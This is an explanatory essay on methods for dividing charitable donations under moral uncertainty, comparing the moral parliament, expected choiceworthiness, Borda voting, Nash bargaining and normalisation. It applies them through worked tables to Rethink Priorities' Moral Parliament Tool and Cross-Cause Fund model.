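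Coefficient Giving increased its global health funding mainly because it expects Good Ventures and other donors to have far more to give in the next few years. It wants to fund the best opportunities now and help charities grow in time to use the later money. It also thinks that advanced AI, if people handle it safely, could make the world much richer and reduce the need for global health funding. It called the $1 billion a one-off surge and warned that the future funding might never arrive. Reid later announced $4.5 billion over three years, which extends the surge beyond 2026.

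The growth in AI grants weakens Karnofsky's 2016 premise that returns in a field like AI risk would fall steeply beyond tens of millions of dollars a year. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety and security in August 2026 alone, and it says the main limit on its impact is staff time. If returns now fall more slowly, the expected-value argument for spreading money is weaker, and honouring the deal made behind the veil would mean a supporter of AI safety gave up more than half of what they could achieve.

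## The moral parliament: the same beliefs, different recommendations

Open Philanthropy set the size of its portions by judgement, but some philosophers have looked for a general rule that turns a person's credence in each moral view into a decision. Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006 that people could imagine their moral views as parties in a parliament, and he worked on the idea with Toby Ord. In *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?* (Bostrom 2009), each view sends delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it, and the delegates bargain with one another and then vote.

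Bargaining lets a small party win on the questions it cares about most by giving way on the others. Bostrom's example is someone with 90% credence in egoism, the view that only one's own interests matter, and 10% in total utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest total happiness. The parliament would mostly vote for selfish actions, but the utilitarian delegates might secure some money for research on existential risk.

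A party with 90% of the votes would normally have no reason to bargain. Bostrom and Ord therefore imagine that the delegates believe an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning. Every vote then matters, and large parties have a reason to seek deals with small ones. The delegates do not know that the option with the most votes always wins. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, tentatively prefer this version, but they show that one can describe most rival aggregation methods as parliaments with different voting rules.

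### One donor, three worldviews, three projects

Suppose a donor has $1 million to give to nets, cage-free campaigns or pandemic prevention. The pandemic project pays poultry farmers to keep fewer birds in each shed, which lowers the risk of a flu pandemic and also spares some hens. The table shows the good done per $1,000, in human life-years, on each worldview. The 20 and the 800 come from the earlier comparison of nets with hen campaigns, and the other figures are invented.

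| Worldview | Credence | Nets | Hen campaigns | Pandemic prevention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only people alive now count | 45% | 20 | 0 | 12 |
| Animals count too | 30% | 20 | 800 | 60 |
| Future people count too | 25% | 20 | 0 | 500 |

Each project does equally well with the first dollar and the last, so diminishing returns play no part.

The simplest method is to act on the favourite theory, the worldview with the highest credence. Here that is the first worldview, at 45%, so everything goes to nets.

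Maximising expected choiceworthiness means multiplying each score by the credence in its row, adding up each column, and choosing the option with the highest total. Nets score 20, hen campaigns score 0.3 × 800 = 240, and pandemic prevention scores 0.45 × 12 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.25 × 500, or about 148, so everything goes to hen campaigns.

Splitting by credence means spending each worldview's share of the money on the best option by that worldview's standards, so 45% goes to nets, 30% to hens and 25% to pandemic prevention.

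Borda voting uses only the order in which each worldview ranks the projects. Under each worldview, a project's score is the number of projects ranked below it minus the number ranked above it, so with three projects each score is 2, 0 or −2. Borda voting then weights each worldview's scores by the credence in that worldview.

- Nets: 0.45 × 2 + 0.3 × (−2) + 0.25 × 0 = 0.3
- Hen campaigns: 0.45 × (−2) + 0.3 × 2 + 0.25 × (−2) = −0.8
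- Pandemic prevention: 0.45 × 0 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.5

Pandemic prevention wins because no worldview ranks it last.

Nash bargaining treats the worldviews as negotiators and looks for the division of money they would agree on. For every possible division, it calculates each worldview's gain compared with what it would get if the talks failed, raises that gain to the power of the worldview's credence, and multiplies the results. It then selects the division with the highest product.

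The best division depends on what happens if the talks fail, which bargaining theorists call the disagreement point. If each worldview would then get its own worst outcome, the best division is about 4% to nets, 26% to hens and 70% to pandemic prevention. Money moved from nets to pandemic prevention loses only 40% of its value to the first worldview and becomes 25 times as valuable to the third. If each worldview would instead spend its own share, no other division makes all three better off, so the split stays at 45% to nets, 30% to hens and 25% to pandemic prevention. The first worldview gets 60% of its best possible outcome from that split but only 46% from the division favouring pandemic prevention, so it would reject the change.

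In Bostrom and Ord's parliament, no group of delegates can find a deal that benefits all its members, so they all vote for their favourites and nets win instead, with 45% of the votes.

| Method | Nets | Hens | Pandemic prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the favourite theory | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Bostrom and Ord's parliament | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Maximise expected choiceworthiness | 0 | 100% | 0 |
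| Borda voting | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Split by credence | 45% | 30% | 25% |
| Nash bargaining, own shares if talks fail | 45% | 30% | 25% |
| Nash bargaining, worst outcomes if talks fail | 4% | 26% | 70% |

The methods differ in how much of the table they use. Following the favourite theory uses only one row. Borda voting uses every row, but only the order of the numbers in each, so replacing the 800 with 61 would not change the result. Maximising expected choiceworthiness also uses the sizes of the numbers and compares them across rows.

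### Comparing the rows

Those comparisons between rows are the weak point of expected choiceworthiness, because the result depends on the scale chosen for each row, just as a hen's average moral weight depended on the unit. If we double every number in the third row, that worldview's recommendations stay the same, but pandemic prevention's average rises to about 273 and overtakes that of hen campaigns.

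The difficulty is worse when the views have little in common. Newberry and Ord use the example of someone deciding whether to eat pork. One theory forbids it absolutely, and another weighs the diner's pleasure against the pig's suffering. It is hard to see how to compare the sizes of the two theories' objections. Philosophers call this the problem of intertheoretic comparisons, and they disagree about whether it can be solved even in principle.

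One response is to stop looking for the true exchange rate and make each theory's influence depend only on its credence, not on the scale of its numbers. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), a paper on training AI agents, calls this principle "Proportional Say". Normalising, as in the comparison of hens and humans, follows this principle while keeping some information about the size of the differences within each theory. Variance voting, the version that Owen Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord consider best, subtracts a theory's average from each of its scores and divides the result by the theory's standard deviation.

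For the first worldview, the average score is 10.7 and the standard deviation is 8.2, so the rescaled score for nets is (20 − 10.7) ÷ 8.2, or about 1.14. Here are all the rescaled scores.

| Worldview | Credence | Nets | Hen campaigns | Pandemic prevention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only people alive now count | 45% | 1.14 | −1.30 | 0.16 |
| Animals count too | 30% | −0.76 | 1.41 | −0.65 |
| Future people count too | 25% | −0.66 | −0.75 | 1.41 |
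| Credence-weighted average | | 0.12 | −0.35 | 0.23 |

Hen campaigns fall from first place to last. Their 800 has become 1.41, the same as the 500 for pandemic prevention. Doubling the numbers in a row no longer changes anything, but the scores also no longer reflect any belief a donor had that far more was at stake for hens.

### Options that nobody would choose

Normalising creates a new problem, because the variance depends on which options are on the list. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) imagine Abdullah, who has four applications to his grant programme and divides his credence between two kinds of utilitarianism, one that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans.

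| Application | All species count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease of humans and some animals | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals in search of a migraine cure | −50 | 0 |

The rat experiments are no better than cash or disease eradication on either view, so adding them as a fourth application should make no difference. But if Abdullah has equal credence in the two views, variance voting selects disease eradication without the rat experiments and cash with them. Their score of −50 on the all-species view greatly increases that view's variance, so rescaling shrinks its differences between the other three applications, and the humans-only view then determines the result.

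Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest calculating the variance only from options that no other option beats on every view. That excludes the rats and restores the first answer.

Borda voting has the same weakness. Suppose the donor with three worldviews adds a vitamin A programme that scores 18 on all three, so it always ranks just behind nets. With four projects, the possible scores on each worldview are 3, 1, −1 and −3. Nets now total 1.3 and pandemic prevention 0.6, so nets win. No worldview ranks vitamin A first, but adding it helps nets because they rank above it on all three. Borda voting therefore violates what economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that adding an option should not change the choice between two existing ones.

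### The case for expected choiceworthiness

In *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, MacAskill and Ord (2018) argue that a donor should maximise expected choice-worthiness whenever the moral theories allow it, and they reject following the favourite theory. Newberry and Ord explain that a main reason for rejecting the favourite-theory approach is that its advice depends on how finely one divides the theories. Suppose someone has 90% credence in utilitarianism and 10% in egoism, but utilitarianism comes in ten versions that each get 9%. Egoism is then the favourite theory, so following it would mean acting on a theory the person is 90% sure is wrong.

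A method that ignores the size of the stakes also gives odd advice. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe someone who is 60% sure that eating meat is fine and 40% sure that it is as bad as cannibalism, and who only slightly prefers the taste. Such a method could recommend the meat, but most people would say this person should eat something else. Expected choiceworthiness explains why, and treats moral doubt like a doctor's doubt about whether a drug will cure or kill.

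The book by MacAskill and colleagues uses voting instead of this method when moral theories only rank options and don't measure how much better one is than another. MacAskill has defended Borda voting for such cases.

The main objection to maximising expected moral choice-worthiness is fanaticism. Rethink Priorities' guide *Metanormative Methods* gives the example of someone with a tiny credence that cutting down a tree is as bad as killing many people. If the number of people is large enough, this theory decides every question about trees. *There is no such thing as expected moral choice-worthiness* (2023) makes a more technical objection, arguing that the quantity is undefined under minimal definitions of a moral theory. It also argues that any method for deciding under moral uncertainty will produce pathological results, so it does not favour the rival methods either.

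Newberry and Ord also criticise the method for rarely selecting a compromise. Suppose two theories score option A at 10 and 1, option B at 1 and 10, and option C at 5 and 5. Many people would choose C, since it is acceptable on both theories. But at least one of A and B always has a higher expected score than C, whatever the credences and exchange rate, because the average of A and B is 5.5 on both theories.

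### The case for bargaining

Nash bargaining can select C. It also needs no exchange rate between theories, and it gives the same answer however finely one divides them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt found two serious faults in it.

Maximising the Nash product is the same as maximising the credence-weighted average of the logarithms of the gains. Each extra unit of gain therefore counts for less, which makes the method averse to moral risk. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine James, who is choosing between a charity for the poor and a charity for animals and feels strongly inclined to give to both. If each view would get its worst outcome without a deal, Nash bargaining recommends dividing the money in proportion to his credences. But it rates a suitably weighted coin toss for the whole sum equally highly, because the two options have the same expected value on each theory. People who want to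 divide their donations would not usually be happy with the coin toss, so the method recommends division for the wrong reason.

The other fault concerns what counts as one decision. Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to work on extinction risk. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. In each cell, the utilitarian score comes first and the common-sense score second.

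| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Give to extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Give to homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny treats these as two separate decisions, Nash bargaining recommends tossing a fair coin for each, and the expected score on both theories is 0. If she treats them as one decision, it recommends letting two die and giving to extinction risk, which follows common sense on the killing and utilitarianism on the money, and scores 9 on both theories. But nobody can consider all the decisions of a lifetime at once, and any smaller bundle is an arbitrary choice. Expected choiceworthiness with a fixed scale gives the same recommendation either way. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of expected choiceworthiness, and that the most plausible reason to disagree is that bargaining resists fanaticism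 better.

Bostrom and Ord's parliament has the same problem with bundling. Its majority preferences can also be cyclic. With three equally likely theories, two thirds of the delegates may prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. Newberry and Ord call this a major defect, but note that avoiding fanaticism almost always has a drawback of this kind.

### The case for a simple split

Harry Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* describes J, a banker who plans to give away most of her earnings. She has 60% credence in a theory that favours global health and 40% in one that favours future generations. The natural answer is to give 60% of her donations to global health and 40% to future generations, but Lloyd says that no earlier theory of moral uncertainty supports this split in her case.

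On Lloyd's view, each theory owns a share of the person's resources in proportion to its credence. The theories may then trade and make contracts, including about future decisions. This gives each theory more influence over the choices that matter most to it, without requiring a comparison of stakes across theories. If theory A plans to use its share in a way theory B considers harmful, B can offer A something to stop. A would lose that payment by going ahead, so it has a reason to take the harm into account. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, explores a similar approach, in which representatives of each theory receive resources in proportion to credence and then bargain.

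Proportionality ignores how much is at stake overall. If the life-years in the donor's table are comparable across rows, the 45/30/25 split has an expected value of about 118, half of what the hen campaigns alone would produce. Someone who trusts the comparison should consider that a large loss, but it is no loss to someone who thinks the comparison is meaningless.

### What people choose as a compromise

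Philosophers usually test these methods against their own intuitions, but Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked the public. Participants in the United States read about three equally large groups of people and three health proposals, and chose "the best compromise". In one kind of case, one proposal cuts the cost of a medical visit by $101 for two groups and $1 for the third, and another cuts it by $51 for everyone. Expected choiceworthiness adds up the benefits, so it favours the unequal proposal (203 against 153). Nash bargaining multiplies them, so it favours the equal one (132,651 against 10,201).

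When the two methods disagreed, people mostly chose the Nash proposal. Participants who saw no charts chose it in 116 of 216 answers and the proposal with the highest sum in 37. With a chart in which area stood for the sum, the counts were 165 and 26, although that chart should have favoured the sum. The answers without charts are less reliable, because those participants picked the obviously best proposal only 42% of the time when both methods agreed on it, not far above the 33% expected from guessing.

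The experiment is good evidence about how people want to treat groups of other people, but weaker evidence about moral uncertainty. Leaving one group with a saving of $1 is unfair to its members, whereas overruling a moral theory wrongs nobody unless the theory is true.

### Rethink Priorities' tool

In 2024 Rethink Priorities released the Moral Parliament Tool, a website where users can apply such methods to their own beliefs. They choose how many delegates each worldview gets, select from 19 hypothetical projects, and pick an aggregation method.

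Each worldview gives a score between 0 and 1 to different kinds of beneficiary, to present and future individuals, to creating good and preventing harm, and to values such as pleasure or justice. It also includes an attitude to risk. For example, the tool's Kantian gives full weight to humans and none to animals, and cares about justice but not pleasure. Each project has a matching profile of whom it benefits and how, a probability of success, and a "scale", which is how much good its success would do if all its effects were valued fully. The tool combines the two profiles to score each project on each worldview. It assumes diminishing returns, so even a single worldview will usually divide its money among several projects.

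Each project's scale is mostly guesswork. The Cassandra Fund, an imaginary campaign to warn the public about existential threats, has a default scale more than 1,000 times that of a tuberculosis project, yet few of the worldviews rank it highly. Making its scale ten times larger moves the fund to the top under expected choiceworthiness and Nash bargaining, but not under approval voting, in which delegates vote for every division of the budget that gives them at least 80% of the most they could get.

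The 80% threshold is also a choice, and changing it can change the winner. If the donor's three worldviews could approve only single projects, nets would win at a threshold of 80%, with 45% of the votes. At a threshold of 50%, the first worldview would also approve pandemic prevention, which would then win with 70%.

Rethink Priorities also filled the parliament with delegates to match the moral views that effective altruists reported in a 2019 survey, in which about two thirds called themselves utilitarians. Using nine projects, three from each main cause, it compared the methods:

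- following the favourite theory favoured work on catastrophic risks;
- expected choiceworthiness divided the money between AI safety and shrimp welfare;
- ranked-choice voting, which repeatedly eliminates the project with the fewest first-place votes, favoured shrimp;
- approval voting spread the money widely, with surprisingly little for standard global health projects;
- splitting by credence and Nash bargaining gave nearly the same result and spread the money most.

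The two methods in the last group agree because the tool assumes that each worldview spends its own share of the budget if bargaining fails, and worldviews with such different favourite projects rarely reach a deal. As a rule of thumb, both sides will accept a compromise project only if each considers it at least half as good as its favourite.

### Davis's exercise

Marcus Davis, the chief executive of Rethink Priorities, used the tool in *We Should Be More Uncertain About Cause Prioritization Based on Philosophical Arguments* (2025) to argue that nobody should be confident about which cause is best. He gave equal credence to every worldview in the tool and included three projects each for global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks. He repeated the exercise with different sets of worldviews, including one with only consequentialist views, which judge actions by their results.

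Given the same beliefs, some methods gave 75% or more of the money to global health, others gave that much to animal welfare, and others to catastrophic risks. In some cases, one cause got nearly all of it. Davis concluded that the choice of method may matter more than the choice of moral theory, especially for someone who divides their credence among many theories.

He then added a tenth project, on reducing the cruellest methods of pest control, to the consequentialist version. The Borda result changed substantially and the others only slightly. The vitamin A example shows how this can happen. But the pest project was a serious candidate on some views, so excluding options that another option beats on every view would not remove it.

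The exercise shows that the methods give different recommendations, but not how much their recommendations would differ for real grants. The projects are imaginary, Rethink Priorities chose the default scales partly so that the rankings would look sensible, and few people have equal credence in every theory on the list, which includes Nietzscheanism.

Davis then asks how good the evidence for any method is. Serious work on the subject began only around 2000. Philosophers support their preferred method with simplified models and with cases where a rival gives an unattractive answer, but every method has such cases, and people disagree about which ones rule a method out. Davis thinks a compelling philosophical argument for expected choiceworthiness is much weaker evidence than one randomised trial in social science. Effective altruists distrust a single trial until others have repeated it,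 so they should distrust the argument more.

He also thinks confidence in one method wouldn't settle much. Suppose a donor has 10% credence in a moral theory and 0.1% in a version that makes the same recommendations but multiplies the stakes by 100,000. Under expected choiceworthiness, the amplified version gets 0.001 × 100,000 = 100 units of influence, against 0.1 for the original. Normalising each theory would prevent this, but there are many ways to normalise.

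### Replies to Davis

One objection is that Davis's own argument is philosophical, so by his standards it deserves little trust. He answers that he objects to high confidence, not to philosophical argument, and that a donor can still rule out charities that do the same job less efficiently.

In the comments, a reader called Lukas objected that Davis treats ethics too much like science. If there are no moral facts beyond what people value on reflection, then choosing one's values may be more like choosing a career than like estimating a quantity. Someone who has thought hard about whether it is good to create happy people, and has reached a firm view, need not act unsure just because others disagree. Disagreement among philosophers does not prove that confidence is a mistake, since many of them are confident themselves. Davis replied that people without shared moral facts would still have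 to combine their differing values, probably by similar methods of bargaining and aggregation. That is true of a foundation or a movement, but it does not answer Lukas's point about an individual with settled convictions.

Another commenter gave 100% credence to one form of utilitarianism, so he needed no aggregation method. Yet he was even less certain than Davis about which causes are best. He estimated that saving human lives affects the welfare of tiny soil animals tens of thousands of times as much as it affects human welfare, and he put the chance that those animals have bad lives at only 55% to 59%. He was therefore unsure whether saving a child does good or harm.

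A third reader asked how anyone could be completely certain of a moral theory, and suggested that a little credence in another one might remove soil animals from consideration. That depends on the aggregation method. If he split his money by credence, 5% credence in a theory that ignores soil animals would move 5% of his budget away from them. If he maximised expected choiceworthiness on a common scale, it would probably move nothing, because the numbers for soil animals are so large.

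No trial can test an aggregation method, so the evidence for any particular method will stay weak, and a donor who refuses to choose one still has to divide the money. Davis thinks this uncertainty favours diversifying, and that someone unsure about both theories and methods would probably not strongly favour any of the three causes. But averaging the recommendations of several methods is itself a method, close to splitting by credence, and the arguments for and against splitting also apply to it.

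## The Cross-Cause Fund: one model for nets, hens and extinction

Davis tested the aggregation methods on imaginary projects. In May 2026 his organisation, Rethink Priorities, began applying them to real donations when it launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which pools donors' money and uses one model to divide it between eight existing funds (Rethink Priorities, 2026). Webster reports in *Cross-Cause Fund* that the first round gave out more than $700,000.

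| Area | Funds that receive money |
|---|---|
| Global health | GiveWell's All Grants Fund; the Lead Exposure Action Fund |
| Animal welfare | the EA Animal Welfare Fund; the Navigation Fund's cage-free fund and its general farm animal fund |
| Catastrophic risks | Sentinel Bio, for biosecurity; Longview Philanthropy's funds for nuclear weapons policy and for AI |

Rethink Priorities estimates that in 2025 only 2% of the resources that effective altruists put into prioritisation went to comparisons across causes. The rest went to dividing money between broad causes, usually by rules of thumb, and to finding the best projects within each. The new model compares the funds directly, without first dividing money between causes. Anyone can run a version of it using their own beliefs on Donor Compass, a free website with a four-question quiz and an advanced mode with all the settings.

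### Effects, time periods and moral weights

For each fund, the researchers simulate how much good $1 million does in the fund's own units, such as years of human life gained or years of chicken suffering prevented. They divide the effects into six time periods. They then represent a worldview as a moral weight for each kind of effect and a discount factor for each period.

Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* goes through examples using data from 31 March 2026. The first worldview counts present and future humans, ignores animals and is neutral about risk. It gives a weight of 1 to a year of life, 0.8 to a year free of disability and 0.3 to doubling a person's income for a year. This is how the life-years saved by GiveWell's fund add up:

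| Period | Life-years saved | Discount factor | Life-years counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 years | 11,706 | 1.00 | 11,706 |
| 5 to 10 years | 910 | 0.95 | 865 |
| 10 to 20 years | 325 | 0.85 | 276 |
| 20 to 100 years | 65 | 0.70 | 46 |
| 100 to 500 years | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Over 500 years | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |

The total is about 12,890. Counting reduced disability and higher incomes raises GiveWell's score to 20,024, or about 20 per $1,000, the same figure used for nets in the comparison with hens.

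Sentinel Bio's score is 1.12 × 10³¹. Nearly all of it comes from the last period, where the fund's expected effect is about 10³² years of human life. If the Earth's population stayed at 8 billion for a billion years, people would live 8 × 10¹⁸ years in total, and even a grant that was certain to prevent extinction could not add more than that. The average must therefore come from simulations in which humanity spreads far beyond the Earth, as in the least likely rows of Tarsney's table.

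The discount factor of 0.10 makes almost no difference to the ranking. Sentinel Bio would still beat GiveWell with any factor above about 2 × 10⁻²⁸ on the last period. A donor with this worldview would therefore have to set the factor to practically zero to change the result.

### Risk profiles

The simulations give a range of outcomes for each fund, and a risk profile turns that range into one number. Rethink Priorities' *Data Viewer (user guide) for Donor Compass and Cross-Cause Fund* defines the profiles. The table applies four of them to an invented project that has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 3% chance of causing 1,000 deaths.

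| Profile | Rule | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | plain expected value | 70 |
| Upside sceptical | gives little or no weight to the best 2.5% of outcomes | about 50 |
| Downside critical | multiplies every loss by five | −50 |
| Combined | does both | about −70 |

Another group of profiles, called weighted linear utility, gives less weight to larger gains and more weight to larger losses.

The upside-sceptical profile matters most in the published examples. It ranks a fund's simulated outcomes from worst to best and counts everything up to the 97.5th percentile in full. Above that, the weight at percentile p is

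weight = e^(−(ln 100 ÷ 1.5) × (p − 97.5))

The weight is about 22% at the 98th percentile, 1% at the 99th and zero from the 99.9th upward. The model then divides by the average weight, which raises the score by about 2%. Rethink Priorities chose a smooth curve to avoid a sudden cut-off between counted and ignored outcomes.

Here are the scores for the same human-focused worldview under both profiles.

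| Fund | Neutral | Upside sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ |
| Nuclear weapons policy | 1.11 × 10³¹ | −5.21 × 10²⁹ |
| AI | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |
| Lead exposure | 18,689 | 16,994 |

GiveWell's score barely changes, because its best simulated outcomes are not much better than its typical ones. The catastrophic-risk funds' scores all turn negative. To see how this can happen, suppose that, of 100 equally likely simulations, 95 have no effect, three raise the risk of extinction and lose 10 each, and two lower it and gain 100 each. The plain average is +1.7. With the two best simulations almost ignored, it is about −0.2. According to the walkthrough, its negative scores mean that the most likely outcome is slightly harmful, but in this example the most likely outcome is no effect.

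The effect is strongest for the AI fund. Its two scores imply that the best 2.5% of simulations add about 2.76 × 10³¹ to the average and all the others subtract about 2.65 × 10³¹. The neutral score is the small difference between these numbers, and it would be negative if the losses were 5% larger. This is why the AI fund scores only a tenth as much as the biosecurity fund, even though many researchers consider AI the largest risk to humanity.

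The upside-sceptical profile discounts extreme gains but keeps extreme losses in full. A donor who distrusts huge numbers in general might want to discount both, but none of the guide's profiles does this. Michael St. Jules mentioned such attitudes to risk in the discussion of the launch, though he was thinking about effects on insects and other invertebrates.

### Diminishing returns

Each fund has a curve showing how much less good a dollar does as the fund receives more money. The model divides the budget into equal parts and assigns them one at a time, each to the fund where it would do the most good given what the funds have already received.

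Under the neutral worldview, the model allocates a budget of $10 million entirely to Sentinel Bio. When it allocates $100 million in steps of $10 million, it alternates between Sentinel Bio and the nuclear fund, whose initial scores differ by only 1%, and gives them $60 million and $40 million respectively. GiveWell still gets nothing, because no realistic diminishing-returns curve could close a gap of 26 orders of magnitude.

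The Cross-Cause Fund uses steps of $2 million and assumes a budget of $200 million, nearly 300 times the $700,000 it gave out in its first round. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* explains that each gift forms part of a "megadonor". If the model had treated the $700,000 as the whole budget, the money would not have filled one step, and diminishing returns would not have affected the allocation. Karnofsky similarly said in 2016 that small donors do not have his reasons to diversify. The fund replies that many donors acting together do have them.

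The assumed budget also affects when money is paid out, because the recommended amount for some of the eight funds is several times their current yearly spending. Rethink Priorities aims to pass on money within eight weeks if a fund has good uses for it, and otherwise holds some back.

### Two worldviews, two methods

Suppose a donor with $10 million to give has 80% credence in the upside-sceptical version of the worldview and 20% in the neutral one. If the donor splits the money by credence, $8 million goes to GiveWell and $2 million to Sentinel Bio. If the donor maximises expected choiceworthiness, all $10 million goes to Sentinel Bio because, according to the walkthrough, the neutral scores of around 10³¹ far outweigh the sceptical scores of around 10⁴.

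That is true of GiveWell's scores but not of the catastrophic-risk funds' scores, which are also enormous on the sceptical view. The next table shows the same calculation for every fund.

| Fund | 20% of neutral score | 80% of sceptical score | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio | 2.24 × 10³⁰ | −0.41 × 10³⁰ | 1.83 × 10³⁰ |
| Nuclear weapons policy | 2.22 × 10³⁰ | −0.42 × 10³⁰ | 1.80 × 10³⁰ |
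| AI | 0.22 × 10³⁰ | −21.68 × 10³⁰ | −21.46 × 10³⁰ |
| GiveWell | 4,005 | 15,837 | 19,842 |
| Lead exposure | 3,738 | 13,595 | 17,333 |

The sceptical view dominates the AI fund's average, which stays negative unless the donor's credence in that view is below about 4%. So extreme numbers can rule out a fund as easily as they can give it the whole budget, and they can come from a view that someone adopted out of caution.

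The method also produces sudden jumps in allocation. Sentinel Bio's average stays positive until the credence in the sceptical view reaches about 95.6%, so the whole $10 million goes to biosecurity at 95% and to GiveWell at 96%.

Splitting the budget by credence has no such jumps, and the walkthrough uses it for larger budgets. With $100 million, 30% credence in the sceptical view and 70% in the neutral one, GiveWell gets $30 million, Sentinel Bio $40 million and the nuclear fund $30 million. The last example adds a view that also counts animals, with 40% credence. It is sceptical of large upsides and gives a chicken a weight of 0.4, a fish 0.3 and a shrimp 0.1.

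| Worldview | Credence | Where its share of $100 million goes |
|---|---|---|
| Humans, including future ones, neutral | 45% | Sentinel Bio $27 million, nuclear $18 million |
| Animals count, upside sceptical | 40% | cage-free campaigns $20 million, EA Animal Welfare Fund $12 million, other animal programmes $8 million |
| Humans only, upside sceptical | 15% | GiveWell $15 million |

The AI fund gets nothing in any of the walkthrough's examples because, when the budget is split among worldviews by credence, a fund gets money only if at least one worldview ranks it near the top.

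### Averaging the methods

At launch, the Cross-Cause Fund used nine aggregation methods, including Nash bargaining. Each method divided the whole budget, and Rethink Priorities averaged the nine results, weighted by its credence in each method. It advises against giving any single method more than half of the credence, and it favours bargaining because bargaining stops one extreme view from dominating the budget.

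Suppose the donor in the $10 million example has 70% credence in splitting by credence and 30% in maximising expected choiceworthiness (both figures are invented). GiveWell then gets 0.7 × 80% = 56%, and Sentinel Bio gets 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 100% = 44%. The 10³¹ estimate can affect at most the 30% of the budget allocated by the second method. Karnofsky's cluster thinking limited the weight of any one argument in much the same way, and both approaches are open to the complaint that, if 10³¹ is a fair estimate, capping its influence gives up nearly all the expected good.

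The final split no longer depends on any one method being right, but it still depends on the credences given to the methods, which are a matter of judgement. Davis has said that he chose the aggregation methods.

### Fourteen worldviews and the resulting split

The fund launched with 14 worldviews. According to one reader, consequentialist worldviews held 60% of the credence, which he thought was far too much. He also objected that the list left out his preferred theory. Five of the 14, which together hold 30% of the credence, are "clueless" worldviews, which give no weight to effects more than 100 years away. The non-consequentialist worldviews are simplified versions of the theories they represent, because the model needs to give each fund a single score and many non-consequentialist theories do not add up benefits in that way.

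At launch, 46% of the money went to animal welfare, with 13% going to the EA Animal Welfare Fund, leaving 33% for the two Navigation Fund programmes. Another reader complained that animals were getting two and a half times as much as human welfare, which implies about 18% for global health and a little over a third for catastrophic risks. Rethink Priorities says on the fund's home page that it is less confident in the split among the three catastrophic-risk funds than in the rest, because that split depends on how much of total extinction risk comes from each danger.

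Rethink Priorities gives several reasons for the large share for animals. Most of the beings that can plausibly suffer are not human, some campaigns help very large numbers of them cheaply, and the results are easier to observe than a fall in extinction risk. Three things limit the share: some worldviews give great weight to future people, some give very little to animals, and the animal funds run out of excellent uses for money sooner than the global health funds do.

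Chris Leong, the first reader to question the 46%, doubted that ordinary animal charities would still matter if AI transforms the world. Davis replied that the model cuts the scores of all funds outside AI by 40% to allow for this. He chose 40% using his own judgement, after informally asking several people, including some at AI companies. Raising the cut to 90% would hardly change the result for animals or AI, but it would reduce the total for catastrophic risks, because the cut also applies to biosecurity and nuclear work.

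The examples above suggest why such a large change has so little effect. Under a neutral worldview, a 90% cut still leaves a score of 10³¹ far above GiveWell's. Under a worldview on which the AI fund is harmful, the fund gets no support however poor the alternatives become.

### What has changed since the launch

Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* describes the current version of the model, which differs from the one in the launch post in several ways.

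| Part of the model | At launch | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregation methods | nine | six |
| Effects in later periods | one discount factor per period | one factor for effects that fade ("wash-out") and another for cluelessness |
| Distrust of extreme estimates | part of the risk profile | a separate setting |
| Animals | one weight per species | a probability that the species matters at all, and a weight if it does |
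| Effects of AI | one discount for all funds outside AI | a separate multiplier for each fund, which can be above 1 |

The change to the animal weights matters to anyone averse to risk. A chicken with a 50% chance of feeling pain as a human does has an expected weight of 0.5, and so does a chicken that certainly feels half as much pain as a human. But helping the first may achieve nothing. If a donor squares the probability of success, as in the earlier comparison of chickens and shrimp, the first chicken counts for 0.25 and the second still counts for 0.5.

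The two new factors for later periods separate reasons for discounting that the old discount combined. A donor may think that a grant's benefits will fade, or that nobody can tell whether its distant effects are good or bad. The model now also separates years of life saved from years lived by people born later, so a donor who does not think it good to bring more people into existence can enter that view directly instead of exaggerating their uncertainty about the future.

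Even with the new factors, the largest scores remain enormous. If wash-out removed 99.9% of the effects beyond 500 years, Sentinel Bio's neutral score would still be around 10²⁸. For a risk-neutral worldview that gives any weight to people born later, the choice is still, in practice, all or nothing. Spreading credence over many worldviews and methods protects against this.

### The 500-year period

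Clara Torres Latorre, a commenter, raised this problem on the day of the launch, asking whether the model was very sensitive to the difference between zero and any other number for the last period. Laura Duffy, a researcher on the model, agreed that it can be, but said the 14 worldviews make the choice less stark because some give the far future no weight. She added that risk aversion can work against the catastrophic-risk funds, because a donor who cares about the far future and fears doing harm will avoid a project that might raise the risk of extinction.

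Duffy also said that the estimates largely assume a time of perils. She called this a weakness, since the risk might stay flat or rise and fall repeatedly. The team chose the assumption partly because it makes the calculation manageable and partly because people who work on these risks commonly hold it.

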